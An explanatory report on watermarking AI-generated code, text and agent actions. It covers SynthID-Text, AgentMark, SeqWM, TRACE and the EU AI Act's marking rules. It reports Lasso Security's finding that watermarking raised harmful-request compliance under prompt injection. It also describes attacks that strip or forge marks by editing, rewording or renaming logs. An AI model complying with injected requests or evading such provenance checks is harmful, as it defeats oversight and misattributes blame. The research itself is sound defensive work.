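None of these methods detected as many as 80% of the programs, even with a false-positive rate of up to 5%. At that rate, a company that screened 10,000 patches written by its employees could wrongly flag 500 of them. The watermark still provides some evidence that would otherwise be missing. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for signs of machine writing without a key, flagged only 12% of StarCoder's HumanEval programs and 3% of its MBPP programs.

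### Comments, names and layout

Language models often add comments to a program or explain it in English underneath. Anyone can delete that text without changing what the program does. Lin and colleagues tested how deleting it affects a watermark, using the 164 HumanEval problems and a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b.

| Watermark | Programs that pass | Detected with the English text | Detected in the code alone |
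|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | – | – |
| Green list on every token | 54.3% | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 54.9% | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 54.9% | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic | 51.2% | 85.4% | 34.8% |

Most of the evidence that SWEET and EWD relied on was in the English text, because both methods favour positions where several tokens were plausible. Such positions are more common in an explanation than in a loop. The watermark is therefore mainly in the part of the answer that is easiest to remove.

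Lin and colleagues designed Code Acrostic to put more of the mark into the code itself. They first count which tokens follow which in a large body of text. They put a token on a secret "cue list" if many different tokens can follow it. The software applies the green list only directly after a cue, and the detector counts only those positions. The detector needs the key and the cue list, but not the model.

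Code Acrostic's detection rate on bare code was about twice SWEET's, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the programs. Its AUROC was only slightly higher than EWD's, at 0.772 against 0.750. When Lin and colleagues made the watermark much stronger, the detection rate reached 59%, but only 38% of the programs passed their tests.

The small differences in the pass column mean little. Each problem counts for 0.6 percentage points, so the model solved three fewer problems with Code Acrostic than without a watermark, and three more with SWEET. The two tables cannot be compared directly because the experiments used different models, settings and thresholds. For example, the ordinary green list had a detection rate on HumanEval of 65% in one experiment and 24% in the other.

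Renaming variables is a harder test than deleting comments, because it changes the code itself. Lin and colleagues cite a finding by Suresh and colleagues that code watermarks are commonly vulnerable to attack. Renaming should weaken a watermark a lot, because each token's score also depends on the few tokens before it. *Watermarking* (2026) gives the usual window for SynthID-Text as four preceding tokens, so changing one token randomises its own score and the scores of the next four.

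Suppose the support agent's patch has 400 tokens, and one variable appears in 12 widely spaced places. Renaming it would randomise 60 scores. Renaming five such variables could randomise 300, leaving a quarter of the patch to test. Renaming the same five would randomise 120 scores if the green list depended on only one preceding token.

Reformatting has a similar effect, since spaces and line breaks are tokens too. A program that rewraps long lines or changes indentation alters tokens throughout the file. Many software teams run such a formatter automatically whenever they save or submit code, so a patch could lose much of its watermark without anyone trying to remove it.

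### SynthID-Text on code

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude use versions of SynthID-Text. Its "non-distortionary" setting preserves the model's probabilities on average. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version in this setting in *Watermarks Without Verification*, because nobody outside the companies can switch the deployed watermarks on and off. They used two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 364 programming problems with ten answers per problem.

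A computer's random draws start from a number called a seed, and two runs with the same seed make the same draws. Nemecek and colleagues generated a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked answer from the same seed, and another unwatermarked answer from a different seed. The last answer is a useful control because it shows how much two ordinary runs differ.

On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs and 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones passed, which is no measurable difference. On Llama, the rate was 60.7% with the watermark and 63.8% without it. Changing the seed caused no comparable drop, so the three-point loss is probably real for that model and configuration. The mathematics of the scheme allows such a loss, because the scheme preserves the average over all possible keys, and a particular key can do somewhat better or worse than the unmarked model.

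On code, the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell the two versions apart. The programs were also short. On Gemma, fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

The same detector identified 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A better detector would find more, because Nemecek and colleagues took an unweighted average of the token scores, while *TextSeal*'s tests of SynthID-Text gave more weight to the early tournament rounds, which hold more of the evidence. In December 2026 the French AI company Mistral published a watermark based on keyed randomness, along with a new detector for it. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91% to 95%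 for 256-token outputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The results on code fit the theoretical trade-off. In the StarCoder experiment, the ordinary green list reached an AUROC of 0.90 on HumanEval, but many fewer of the generated programs worked.

### Translations and summaries

A translation task also largely dictates the output, but it differs from writing a line of code because a German sentence may have dozens of good English translations, even if each is quite predictable after its first few words. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) argue in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that token-by-token watermarks waste this choice. By the fifth word, the first four have already ruled out most of the alternatives.

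An older method called SemStamp marks whole sentences instead:

1. An "embedding" model converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, which represents its meaning as a point in space.
2. Random planes cut that space into regions, and a keyed function makes some regions green and the others red.
3. The language model writes complete sentences until one falls in a green region or it runs out of attempts.

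This works for stories and news articles, where the next sentence could be about many things. But all good translations of one sentence have nearly the same meaning, so their points lie close together and usually fall in the same region. If that region is red, the model must give either a bad translation or a good one without the watermark. Le and colleagues call this "region collapse".

The measurements used 100 good answers per task. Under SemStamp, the average similarity between translations was 0.97, where 1 means that the points representing two translations lie in the same direction. The entropy of the regions, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly across them, was 0.19 for translations and 0.71 for open-ended text.

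Their own method, SeqMark, samples several likely answers, subtracts their average point from each one, and divides what remains into regions. The shared meaning largely cancels out, so small differences in wording decide which region an answer falls in. The average similarity between translations fell to 0.01, and the region entropy rose to 0.81.

Le and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which runs to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are watermarked) with recall (the share of watermarked texts that are flagged). SeqMark scored 77 for single-sentence translations and 90 for summaries, compared with 66 and 60 for SemStamp and 46 and 45 for the ordinary green list. SWEET scored no higher than 51 on either task. A standard measure of translation quality barely changed, from 87.4 without a watermark to 87.1 with SeqMark.

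These are large improvements, but the detector still makes many errors. Its precision on translations was 77%. If the test set had equal numbers of watermarked and human texts, the detector flagged about 23% of the human translations. With only one sentence to check, an unrelated sentence can land in a green region by chance. Checking more sentences would lower that rate.

SeqMark also depends on having several good answers to spread out, so it can't help with a forced output such as the refund call.

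### Lasso Security's test of tool calls

In September 2026, Andrea Siposova of Lasso Security published *The Provenance Tax*, which reports an experiment on whether SynthID-Text changes an agent's behaviour. Lasso sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in risks to those agents. *The Provenance Tax* uses "sampling drift" to mean changes in a model's or agent's behaviour caused by watermarked sampling.

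The tool-call test used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that gives a model a request and descriptions of the available functions, then compares its call with accepted answers. According to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *Lasso*, a trade-press report, Lasso ran each item with and without the watermark at temperatures of 0.001, 0.7 and 1.0, using the same seed and the same batches in the same order. At 0.001, as at temperature zero, the model's choice of tokens has almost no randomness for the watermark to use.

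The most detailed figures are in *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language account of the study. Blanco lists seven open models: Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-3.2-8B, two Qwen3 models and two Gemma-3 models. The summary on Lasso's own page gives the number as six. All the models ran with the standard public version of SynthID-Text and 30 tournament rounds.

Tool-calling accuracy fell on six of the seven models. If the watermark had no average effect and each model were an independent test, accuracy would fall on six or more models about 6% of the time. The models answered the same questions, so they aren't fully independent. The pattern therefore suggests a small average loss but doesn't establish one.

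Lasso also measured "churn", or how often the two runs in a pair disagreed. On Phi-4, the watermarked and unwatermarked runs disagreed on 16.8% of tool-call decisions. An operator who compared only average scores would miss this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if 89 calls in 1,000 pairs go from right to wrong and 79 go from wrong to right, the runs disagree in 168 cases, but the score drops by only one percentage point.

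The refusal test used harmful requests, some with a prompt injection meant to make the model comply. On Gemma-3-27b, churn rose from 6.0%, presumably on the same requests without the injected text, to 23.5% with it. The net increase in compliance was up to 12.5 percentage points. If this figure and the 23.5% describe the same runs, the watermark changed about 18% of the answers from refusal to compliance and 5.5% from compliance to refusal.

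This change is much more lopsided than the one in the tool-call example and harder to dismiss as noise. But 12.5 points is the largest shift, and Lasso Security found that the effect depends on both the model and the key. A different key might produce a smaller shift or make the same model refuse more often.

### Why prose tests don't settle the question

The main evidence that SynthID-Text does not reduce the quality of responses comes from Google. *Watermarking* recounts that Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant loss. Nemecek and colleagues report that human evaluations of watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities also show no loss. They note that Google ran the live test itself and published only aggregate results.

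Anthropic also tells users that its watermark has no practical effect on quality or content. It has not released matched outputs with and without the watermark, so outsiders can't check this for Claude.

Nemecek and colleagues ran their own prose test on 500 open-ended prompts. A language model judging unlabeled answers preferred the watermarked one 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, counting ties as half. On Llama, changing the seed altered the predictability of the text more than the watermark did. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make ordinary prose worse for readers.

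A changed token usually matters more in a tool call than in prose, as with the amount in the refund call. Vaughan-Nichols's other examples are a different account number, file path, search query or recipient. User ratings of chatbot answers would be very unlikely to reveal such a change, even if it happened once in a thousand calls.

Tool calls are also more repetitive. Suppose the support agent forwards complaints with a call that contains a recipient field, and for a typical complaint the model gives "billing" a probability of 60% and "support" 40%. The few tokens just before the recipient are the same in every call, so with a fixed key "billing" and "support" get the same keyed scores every time. In a tournament round with two candidates, if "support" has the higher score, "billing" wins only when both candidates are "billing", which happens 36% of the time. If "billing" has the higher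 score, it wins 84% of the time, and if the scores tie, it wins 60% of the time.

Averaged over all keys, "billing" still has its original 60% probability. But for a provider that keeps one key, 30 rounds usually push the result close to "always billing" or "always support". These biases largely cancel out in prose, where the same few tokens rarely lead up to the same choice, but in structured output the same tokens may lead up to it in thousands of calls. More generally, Nemecek and colleagues describe how repeated answers to one prompt become more alike with a fixed key. This would help explain why Lasso's results depended on the key.

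Mistral tested its own watermark on agentic benchmarks as well as on quality and found no significant difference. Agentic benchmarks are more relevant here than a prose test, and the result is evidence against a large average loss from watermarking in general. However, Mistral's scheme is not SynthID-Text. It chooses one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, which should weaken the repeated bias. A benchmark average also doesn't show how many individual calls changed.

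### Watermark or ordinary randomness

Lasso's pairs share everything except the watermark, so the watermark must have caused the differences between them. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a study of watermarks in medical text, uses same-seed pairs for the same reason. But in ordinary use, an agent doesn't usually reuse the same random draws, so it might call a different tool tomorrow even without a watermark.

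In the choice between "billing" and "support", two ordinary runs with different seeds disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A run with a watermark whose key decides the choice also disagrees with an ordinary run 48% of the time, averaged over keys. Two ordinary runs with the same seed never disagree, so a comparison with that baseline would make the watermark seem disruptive, even though the disagreement would be no greater than the model's usual variation.

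Lasso compared the watermark with a change of temperature and found that the watermark caused more churn on some models. A temperature change is a weak standard for comparison if the seed stays the same. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 would raise the probability of "billing" from 60% to about 64%, so with the same random draw the choice would change only about 4% of the time, far less often than with a new seed.

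Nemecek and colleagues used a more informative control, an unwatermarked run with a different seed. If a new seed also changed about 17% of Phi-4's decisions, those changes would be ordinary randomness, but same-seed pairs alone can't show whether it does. New seeds should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so they shouldn't cause a net shift. The lower tool-call scores and the extra compliance are therefore more worrying than the changed decisions overall, but only tests with many keys and many seeds could show how large these two effects typically are.

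According to Blanco, Lasso recommends that developers repeat their safety tests with the exact watermark configuration they will use. This makes sense whichever explanation is right, because an agent with a narrow margin between refusing and complying is unreliable with or without a watermark.

### Detecting the mark in a tool call

Lasso's experiment tested how the watermark affects a tool call, not whether a detector could later find it there. Gu, Lin and Nemecek and their colleagues measured detection rates for programs and prose. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper about marking an agent's choice of actions, comes closer to measuring detection in tool calls. It tested SynthID-Text together with its own watermark on ToolBench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by calling tools, and the SynthID-Text detection rate was 96.6%.

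That figure doesn't measure detection on the calls' JSON alone. *AgentMark* presents SynthID-Text as a way to protect the final content against rewriting, and the content of a tool-use session can include ordinary sentences as well as function names and arguments. Since detection on code was close to guessing, the sentences may well have supplied most of the evidence. To measure detection on the calls alone, researchers would have to keep only the function names and arguments, fix the false-positive rate, and score single calls separately from whole sessions.

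## Experiments that mark an agent's choice of actions

The tokens of a tool call may be almost forced even when the agent was free to decide whether and when to make the call. The support agent could look up the order before or after reading the checkout code, and the customer would get the same refund. Several research groups therefore put the watermark in the agent's choice or order of actions, where several options would work equally well. These behavioural watermarks are the strongest argument against the claim that an agent's actions cannot be marked.

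An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, argue that token watermarks work poorly for agents for two reasons. A token watermark nudges individual tokens, so it mostly affects how the model phrases a decision and has little effect on which tool it picks. They add that the detector never sees the tokens, so it can't find whatever signal remains. They base this second point on *On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, which found that on 24 of them users see the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The second point is a good argument about outside investigators, but it doesn't apply to a provider that stores its model's output and so still has the tokens.

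### How AgentMark chooses an action

An agent's output doesn't normally show how likely it was to take each action. AgentMark changes the prompt so that the model lists every available action with a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Software outside the model then chooses the action.

The worked example in *AgentMark* is an agent that helps a user buy a ticket. It has already searched and booked, and it gives its next action these probabilities: search 40%, book 25%, pay 15%, check in 12%, modify 8%. Ordinary software would draw one of the five at random. AgentMark does the following:

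1. It splits the probabilities into groups whose members are equally likely. The groups are search alone (with a total weight of 15%), the top two actions (20%), the top three (9%), the top four (16%) and all five (40%).
2. It combines the secret key with the context of the step, such as the step number and the recent history, to compute random-looking numbers. One of these numbers, 0.62, selects the group of all five.
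3. It takes the next bits of a hidden identifier, here 01, and scrambles them with the key, which gives 10.
4. In binary, 10 is the number 2. Another keyed number shifts it by 1 to 3, and counting from zero, action 3 is "check in".

Averaged over all keys, each action keeps the probability the model gave it. For example, "Check in" belongs only to the last two groups, so its chance is a quarter of 16% plus a fifth of 40%, which is 12%.

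This guarantee applies to the list of probabilities, which may not match how the agent would otherwise behave. For example, an agent that always took its most probable action would never have checked in at this step. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) obtained probabilities in two ways, by asking the model to state them and by reading them from its token probabilities. The two methods gave very different estimates of how much choice each step offered, with a correlation of only 0.13.

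The agent's success rate on tasks is the better test. On ToolBench, the model DeepSeek-Chat solved 59.7% of tasks with AgentMark and 59.9% without it. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, success rates with and without AgentMark were 89.3% and 89.5% on familiar kinds of task, and 97.5% and 96.8% on unfamiliar ones. A green list applied to actions cut success on the familiar tasks to 78.8% and increased the steps in solved ones from about 20 to 26. AgentMark therefore seems to have little effect on success on average, although the ToolBench results varied by several points between runs, enough to hide a small loss.

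### How the detector recovers the identifier

The detector needs the key and, for every step, the chosen action, the context and the probability list. It uses these to rebuild the groups and the shift, find the position of the chosen action and read the bits. In the ticket example, "check in" gives 10, which unscrambles to 01. A step with only one possible action gives no bits.

Logs often have gaps, so AgentMark spreads the identifier across the hidden bits. Each hidden bit records whether the sum of a keyed selection of the identifier's bits is odd (1) or even (0). The detector can then solve for the identifier from any steps that survive, as long as it has enough of them. It checks the solution against the surplus bits, each of which would fit only half the time if the log were unmarked. With eight surplus bits, the false-positive rate was 0.4% in 1,000 simulated trials, and with 14 or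 more there were no false positives. The simulated logs consisted of random bits, so the trials confirm the mathematics but don't test real unmarked agents.

A ToolBench task yielded about 4.9 bits, and an ALFWorld task yielded between 25 and 28. The false-positive test used a 128-bit identifier, which would take about 28 ToolBench tasks to recover with eight surplus bits. With the same surplus, an 8-bit identifier, which can distinguish 256 deployments, would take three or four.

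*AgentMark* tested detection with steps missing, using an 8-bit identifier and only 25 trajectories, all long enough for the detector to succeed when no steps were missing. The test shows that the code tolerates gaps, but not how often typical tasks are long enough for detection.

Rewording disrupted the watermark more. When another model rewrote the game's descriptions without changing any facts, the agent chose the same action in only 49% of steps, and the detector recovered 16.8% of the bits. Ji and colleagues found that the released test script kept each step's original key. In real use, AgentMark derives that key from the context, so rewording would also change the key and probably destroy more of the signal.

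### Marking the order of actions

SeqWM, the scheme of An and colleagues, needs only the key, the sequence of actions and the options available at each step. It combines the key with the agent's last three actions to select eight small sets of favoured next actions. The more sets an action belongs to, the more its probability rises, by a factor of up to 7.4 relative to an action in none of them. For example, the key might favour "edit file" after "read order, read code, run tests", but something else after a different three actions.

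The detector goes through the log, checks whether each action belongs to the sets that the previous three actions select, and counts the matches. It then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. Without a watermark, the real key would outscore all of them only about one time in a thousand. An agent that repeats itself could get a misleadingly high score under an ordinary statistical test, but here the repetition affects the random keys' scores too.

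An older scheme, Agent Guide, tied the favoured actions to the step number. Deleting one entry shifted every later action by one place, so the detector compared each one with the wrong set of favoured actions. In SeqWM, a deleted entry disturbs at most four checks. An and colleagues found that detection stayed nearly perfect when few entries were deleted and declined gradually as more were deleted, but they did not test rewording.

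An and colleagues tested three small open models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and OASIS, a simulated social network. The detector found the watermark in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The scores they predicted imply that it pooled at least 386 actions on ToolBench and at least about 700 on ALFWorld. A ToolBench task allowed at most six actions, so the evidence there came from at least 64 tasks.

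SeqWM changes the agent's choices, and the settings used in the experiments changed them a lot. Before applying the watermark, the software raised every probability below 20% to 20%. If an agent gave one action a 96% probability and four others 1% each, this step alone would lower the first action's chance to about 55%. An and colleagues write that the agents remained useful, but they give no task-success rates, so their evidence that the watermark is harmless is much weaker than their evidence that it can be detected.

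### Logs that someone has edited

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that resells another developer's agent under its own name. The reseller stores the agent's logs for billing, so it can edit them before anyone tests them for a watermark. It might delete entries, reword them or replace the names of tools. Deletions defeat a key that depends on an entry's position, and rewording defeats one that depends on its content, so TRACE uses two watermarks.

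One watermark is in the choice of action. It applies the rule of Aaronson's text watermark to actions instead of tokens, using keyed numbers that depend on the previous step's actions. The other is in the number of log entries, which doesn't change when entries are reworded. The key selects about half of the decisions by position, and after each of these the software adds an entry that repeats information already in the log and calls no tool.

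With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent's model, TRACE had little effect on task success. The success rate was 76.6% with the watermarks and 77.2% without them on ToolBench, 83.6% and 82.4% on familiar ALFWorld tasks, and 81.1% and 81.3% on unfamiliar ones. The logs grew by 11 or 12 entries per ALFWorld task.

Gao and colleagues then attacked pooled logs from about 120 ToolBench tasks. When they deleted 70% of the observations (the entries that hold tool results), the score for the choice of actions fell from 11.3 standard deviations above chance to 4.1, which is still detectable. When a language model replaced every recorded action with another plausible one, that score fell to 3.5 standard deviations below chance, but the entry-count score stayed at 14.3 above. The same replacement lowered AgentMark's score from 15.9 above chance to 4.0 below. Deleting 70% of the observations and replacing at least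 60% of the actions hid both of TRACE's watermarks. Deleting 50% and replacing 80% also hid both, but narrowly.

However, the attack deleted observations at random. A reseller that recognised the redundant entries could remove only those and then rewrite the actions, without losing any useful information. The remaining defence would be to compare the reseller's log with the provider's own record of what the agent executed, which Gao and colleagues propose. They also assume that the reseller can't delete the agent's decisions, only the results that follow them.

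Ji and colleagues address renaming by marking an action's meaning rather than its name. Their software sorts 2,128 tools into 100 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions. If a log shows `dispatch_mail` where the agent used `send_email`, both names will probably fall in the same cluster. The key and the previous cluster determine which clusters the agent should favour next.

They compared this method with AgentMark and with a scheme like SeqWM that uses exact tool names. All three used the same underlying tasks from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the share of test sets, each containing 20 ToolBench trajectories, in which the detector found the watermark.

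| Watermark | Intact log | 30% of steps deleted | Tools renamed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMark, 64-bit identifier | 77% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentMark, 16-bit identifier | 97% | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| Exact tool names | 100% | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| Clusters of tools | 78% | 48% | 53% | 34% |

The two schemes in the lower rows had a false-positive rate of 1%. AgentMark's theoretical rate is far lower, about 1 in 65,000 for the 16-bit identifier. Clusters clearly withstood renaming better than exact names did, but AgentMark with a short identifier did better than clusters in every column except the last. AgentMark's detector needs the probability list for each step, which an edited log might not contain.

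On ALFWorld, with only three trajectories in each set, the cluster method detected 92% to 97% of renamed logs across five models, while the exact-name method detected at most 1%. With 30% of steps deleted, the cluster method detected 65% to 79%.

Ji and colleagues measured how often the marked agent made the same choice as an unmarked one, which was 72% to 83% of the time on ToolBench and 56% to 70% on ALFWorld. They didn't measure task success, and their ToolBench runs included no feedback from real tools that would have shown whether the different choices mattered.

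### Forging a mark

An attacker might also want to forge a watermark so that someone else's agent gets the blame. Ji and colleagues showed that if the clusters are public, an attacker can learn from one marked trajectory which clusters the key favours and choose new actions from them. These forgeries succeeded every time. To make forgery harder, the researchers divided the tools using secret planes. Forgeries still passed 21% of the time with eight planes, but only 1.2% of the time with 64.

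The remedy doesn't help if the attacker copies marked actions. Ji and colleagues built new sequences from pairs of consecutive actions in genuine logs. The detector accepted between 76% and 98% of these forgeries, compared with 88% to 98% of the owner's real logs. Someone with enough of the shop's old logs could therefore forge a session that the detector would attribute to the shop's agent.

### Pooling many actions

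Behavioural watermarks face the same limit on short outputs as text watermarks. Gao and colleagues proved that their scheme gets no signal from a forced decision. If a customer's complaint and the shop's rules determine the refund, then both the refund call and the agent's decision to make it are forced. If an agent was equally likely to delete a build folder or leave it alone, its decision carries one bit.

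Suppose each session with the support agent includes two choices between equally likely actions, such as whether to read the order or the code first. Under TRACE's scoring rule, each choice raises the expected score by 0.5, and the score has a standard deviation of about 1 per decision. After 32 sessions, or 64 decisions, the expected surplus is 32 and the standard deviation is 8, so the expected total is four standard deviations above chance.

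Detection in the experiments also depended on length. ToolBench tasks had only about 1.4 decisions with more than one option, and Gao and colleagues found that none of the schemes they tested could reliably detect a watermark in a single task at a false-positive rate of 1%. When ten tasks were pooled, TRACE's entry-count watermark was detectable every time. ALFWorld tasks had 23 to 25 decisions each, and the detection rate from a single task was 85% to 94%, depending on the watermark and the test set. The much higher scores in *TRACE*, close to 100 standard deviations above chance, come from pooling roughly 3,000 decisions.

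This is useful for finding out whether a company has been reselling an agent for months, but less so for settling one disputed refund. The investigator has to collect sessions that all come from the same agent, and in a dispute their source may be what is in doubt. A positive result also describes the collection as a whole. Ji and colleagues mixed marked and unmarked behaviour, and the detector still flagged 44% of the logs when a quarter of the steps came from an unmarked source, and 12% when half did. If an employee had typed one refund among hundreds of the agent's actions, the pooled result would hardly change.

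*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) aims to locate changes in a coding agent's log. The software inserts extra read-only actions as "seals", whose form depends on a key and on the edits and tests that came before. Changing one of those steps breaks a nearby seal. The detector caught 95.5% to 100% of single changes at the positions the scheme covers, depending on the agent and model. It can narrow a change down to a stretch of the log, but not to an individual action. The seals don't depend on full commands or tool results, so someone could alter a command's details without breaking a seal.

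### Whether equivalent actions carry equal risk

AgentWM, the scheme of Wang and colleagues, relies most directly on equivalent actions. It uses 101 sets of tools or tool sequences that achieve the same result. For each customer, it selects 5 to 20 of these sets and makes the agent use one member of each more often. Wang and colleagues had a language model check each set, ran the alternatives in a test environment, and inspected 50 of the sets by hand.

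Their examples are equivalent in outcome when everything goes well:

- Sending an email through Gmail or through Outlook delivers the same message, but a different company handles the customer's data.
- A European and an American address for the same service may return the same answer, although it can matter legally where the data goes.
- Moving a file and copying it before deleting the original leave the same file in the same place. If the copy is incomplete and the deletion goes ahead, the second method loses data.

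A test that compares final results or average task success would miss these differences, since an agent can solve as many tasks as before while taking riskier actions in some of them. The support agent might settle the complaint with either a refund or a store credit, but the shop would not want the choice to depend on a secret key. Similarly, moving the build folder to a recycle bin would free the same name as deleting it.

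Zeng and colleagues avoid most of this risk by hiding the owner's identifier only in how the agent reads files, such as whether it opens a whole file or just part of it. This choice can affect what text the agent sees, and so influence its later steps, but it doesn't change the file. With both the identifier and the seals, the agents solved 26.9% of their programming tasks at the first attempt, compared with 26.3% without them. The detector recovered the correct 6-bit identifier in all 27 groups of trajectories.

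Restricting the watermark in this way is sensible, but it puts the evidence in the less important actions. The support agent's log might carry a mark in how the agent read the order and the code, but not in the refund or the deletion. An investigator would then have to infer that whoever read the files also sent the money.

### Who supplies the log

The record that the detector receives limits how informative the mark can be, and AgentWM deliberately alters that record. After the agent produces its trajectory, the software replaces some of the listed actions with equivalents before the customer sees them, so the list may name Outlook for an email that went through Gmail. This would make the log less accurate for an investigator.

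Wang and colleagues accept this because they want to catch copied models. If a competitor trains a model on the marked records, the model learns the same unusual preferences, and the owner can test for them by sending it thousands of tasks. With suitable thresholds, detection was nearly perfect on 12 copied and 12 clean models in each of three subject areas. Twelve clean models is a small sample, though, and a test that wrongly flagged one model in ten would have a 28% chance of flagging none of them. Copies trained on marked records solved 64% to 66% of business tasks, about the same as a copy trained on unmarked records, but a language model simulated the tools used in those tasks. Attackers who knew the general method could identify few of the marked actions, and their attempts to remove them made the records much less useful as training data.

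ActHook also marks training data. According to An and colleagues, it adds extra actions and a secret phrase to some training trajectories, and a model trained on them tends to repeat those actions when the phrase appears in its input. An investigator can't use either scheme to find out who sent a particular refund.

The other schemes mark an agent's actions as it works, but someone (the shop, in the example) still has to keep the log and hand it over. AgentMark's detector would need the shop to have stored the probability list and exact context for each step. TRACE's detector would need the list of actions available at each decision, from a source that nobody could edit. The shop could also leave out a session, and the watermarks in the remaining sessions would not show that it was missing.

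It also matters who holds the key. Zeng and colleagues state that anyone with their key can produce a valid mark for any identifier, so a shop that held it could write a false session and mark it. If the model's provider held the key, the provider would need to control how the agent selects its actions, which the operator's software does in many deployments. An intruder could also use the shop's stolen password to run a different agent, whose actions would carry no mark. Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographically signed logs wherever a trusted logger can create them, and offer their watermark for cases where the released log has no signatures to check.

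## What deployed watermarks and EU rules leave unmarked

The watermarks that AI companies have deployed are in the text itself, not in an agent's choice of actions. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs in 2026, when a European Union law began to require providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. Much of what an agent writes is outside that law, including some long outputs that could carry a watermark quite well.

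### Claude's watermark in use

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's tournament scheme. Anthropic is adding the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, but will apply it worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

Anthropic adds the watermark at the level of the model, so it applies whichever product someone uses. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, an Anthropic help page, lists the chat application, the API (which other companies' software uses to call the model), the coding agent Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Claude Tag. Text from supported models also carries the mark when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. If the shop's support agent ran on a supported Claude model, its email, patch and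 presumably tool calls would all come from a model with the watermark switched on.

In November 2026 the supported models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2, and four older ones had only partial support. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related sampling settings. Developers often lower the temperature to make an agent more predictable, so they could accidentally weaken the watermark.

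Even with the watermark on, Anthropic expects little signal in short or factual text, and generally less in code than in other text. If Claude corrects the grammar of a human's essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark.

Anthropic says that the watermark "isn't applied" where the output has to be exact. This probably means that the watermark runs at every position but has no effect where the output is forced. Anthropic doesn't describe a switch that turns it off for sums and program syntax, and SynthID-Text doesn't need one. If the watermark does run at every position, it can still influence a tool call wherever the model has a real choice, which is the situation that Lasso Security tested on open models.

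The detector is in private preview, and Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Businesses can also apply if they need to check their own Claude outputs to meet their obligations under the Act. A police officer investigating the shop's refund could therefore ask for a test, and the shop might qualify too, but the customer who received the email could not run one herself.

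### What OpenAI, Google and others mark

According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began watermarking images in May, added audio in July and announced the extension to text in the EU on 5 October. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the text watermark is for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and that API customers can opt in. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, describes it as covering code as well as prose. OpenAI's tests show that editing can weaken the text watermark.

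In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and it is giving researchers access to the detector first.

For tracing agents, the biggest difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's is in the API. Companies that build their own agents usually call a model through an API. Anthropic watermarks API text from supported Claude models by default, anywhere in the world, while OpenAI does so only if the agent's developer opts in. If the shop's developers used an OpenAI model and never opted in, a test would find no watermark even in the 300-word email, so the investigator could not tell from the test whether the agent or an employee wrote it.

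Google has watermarked Gemini's text for longer. The United Nations University (UNU) cites industry coverage that the company uses its SynthID watermarks for text, photos, audio and video. Google has also given away the text version, and in 2024 Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced that developers could add it to other models through Transformers, a widely used software library. Whoever runs an open model decides whether to use the watermark, and an intruder who runs one on a private server has no reason to.

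The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of the EU's code of practice that covers marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list. Signatories promise to follow the code's measures, but they may not yet have a working text watermark. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU.

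### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article exempts systems that only help with standard editing, systems that don't substantially alter the user's input, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

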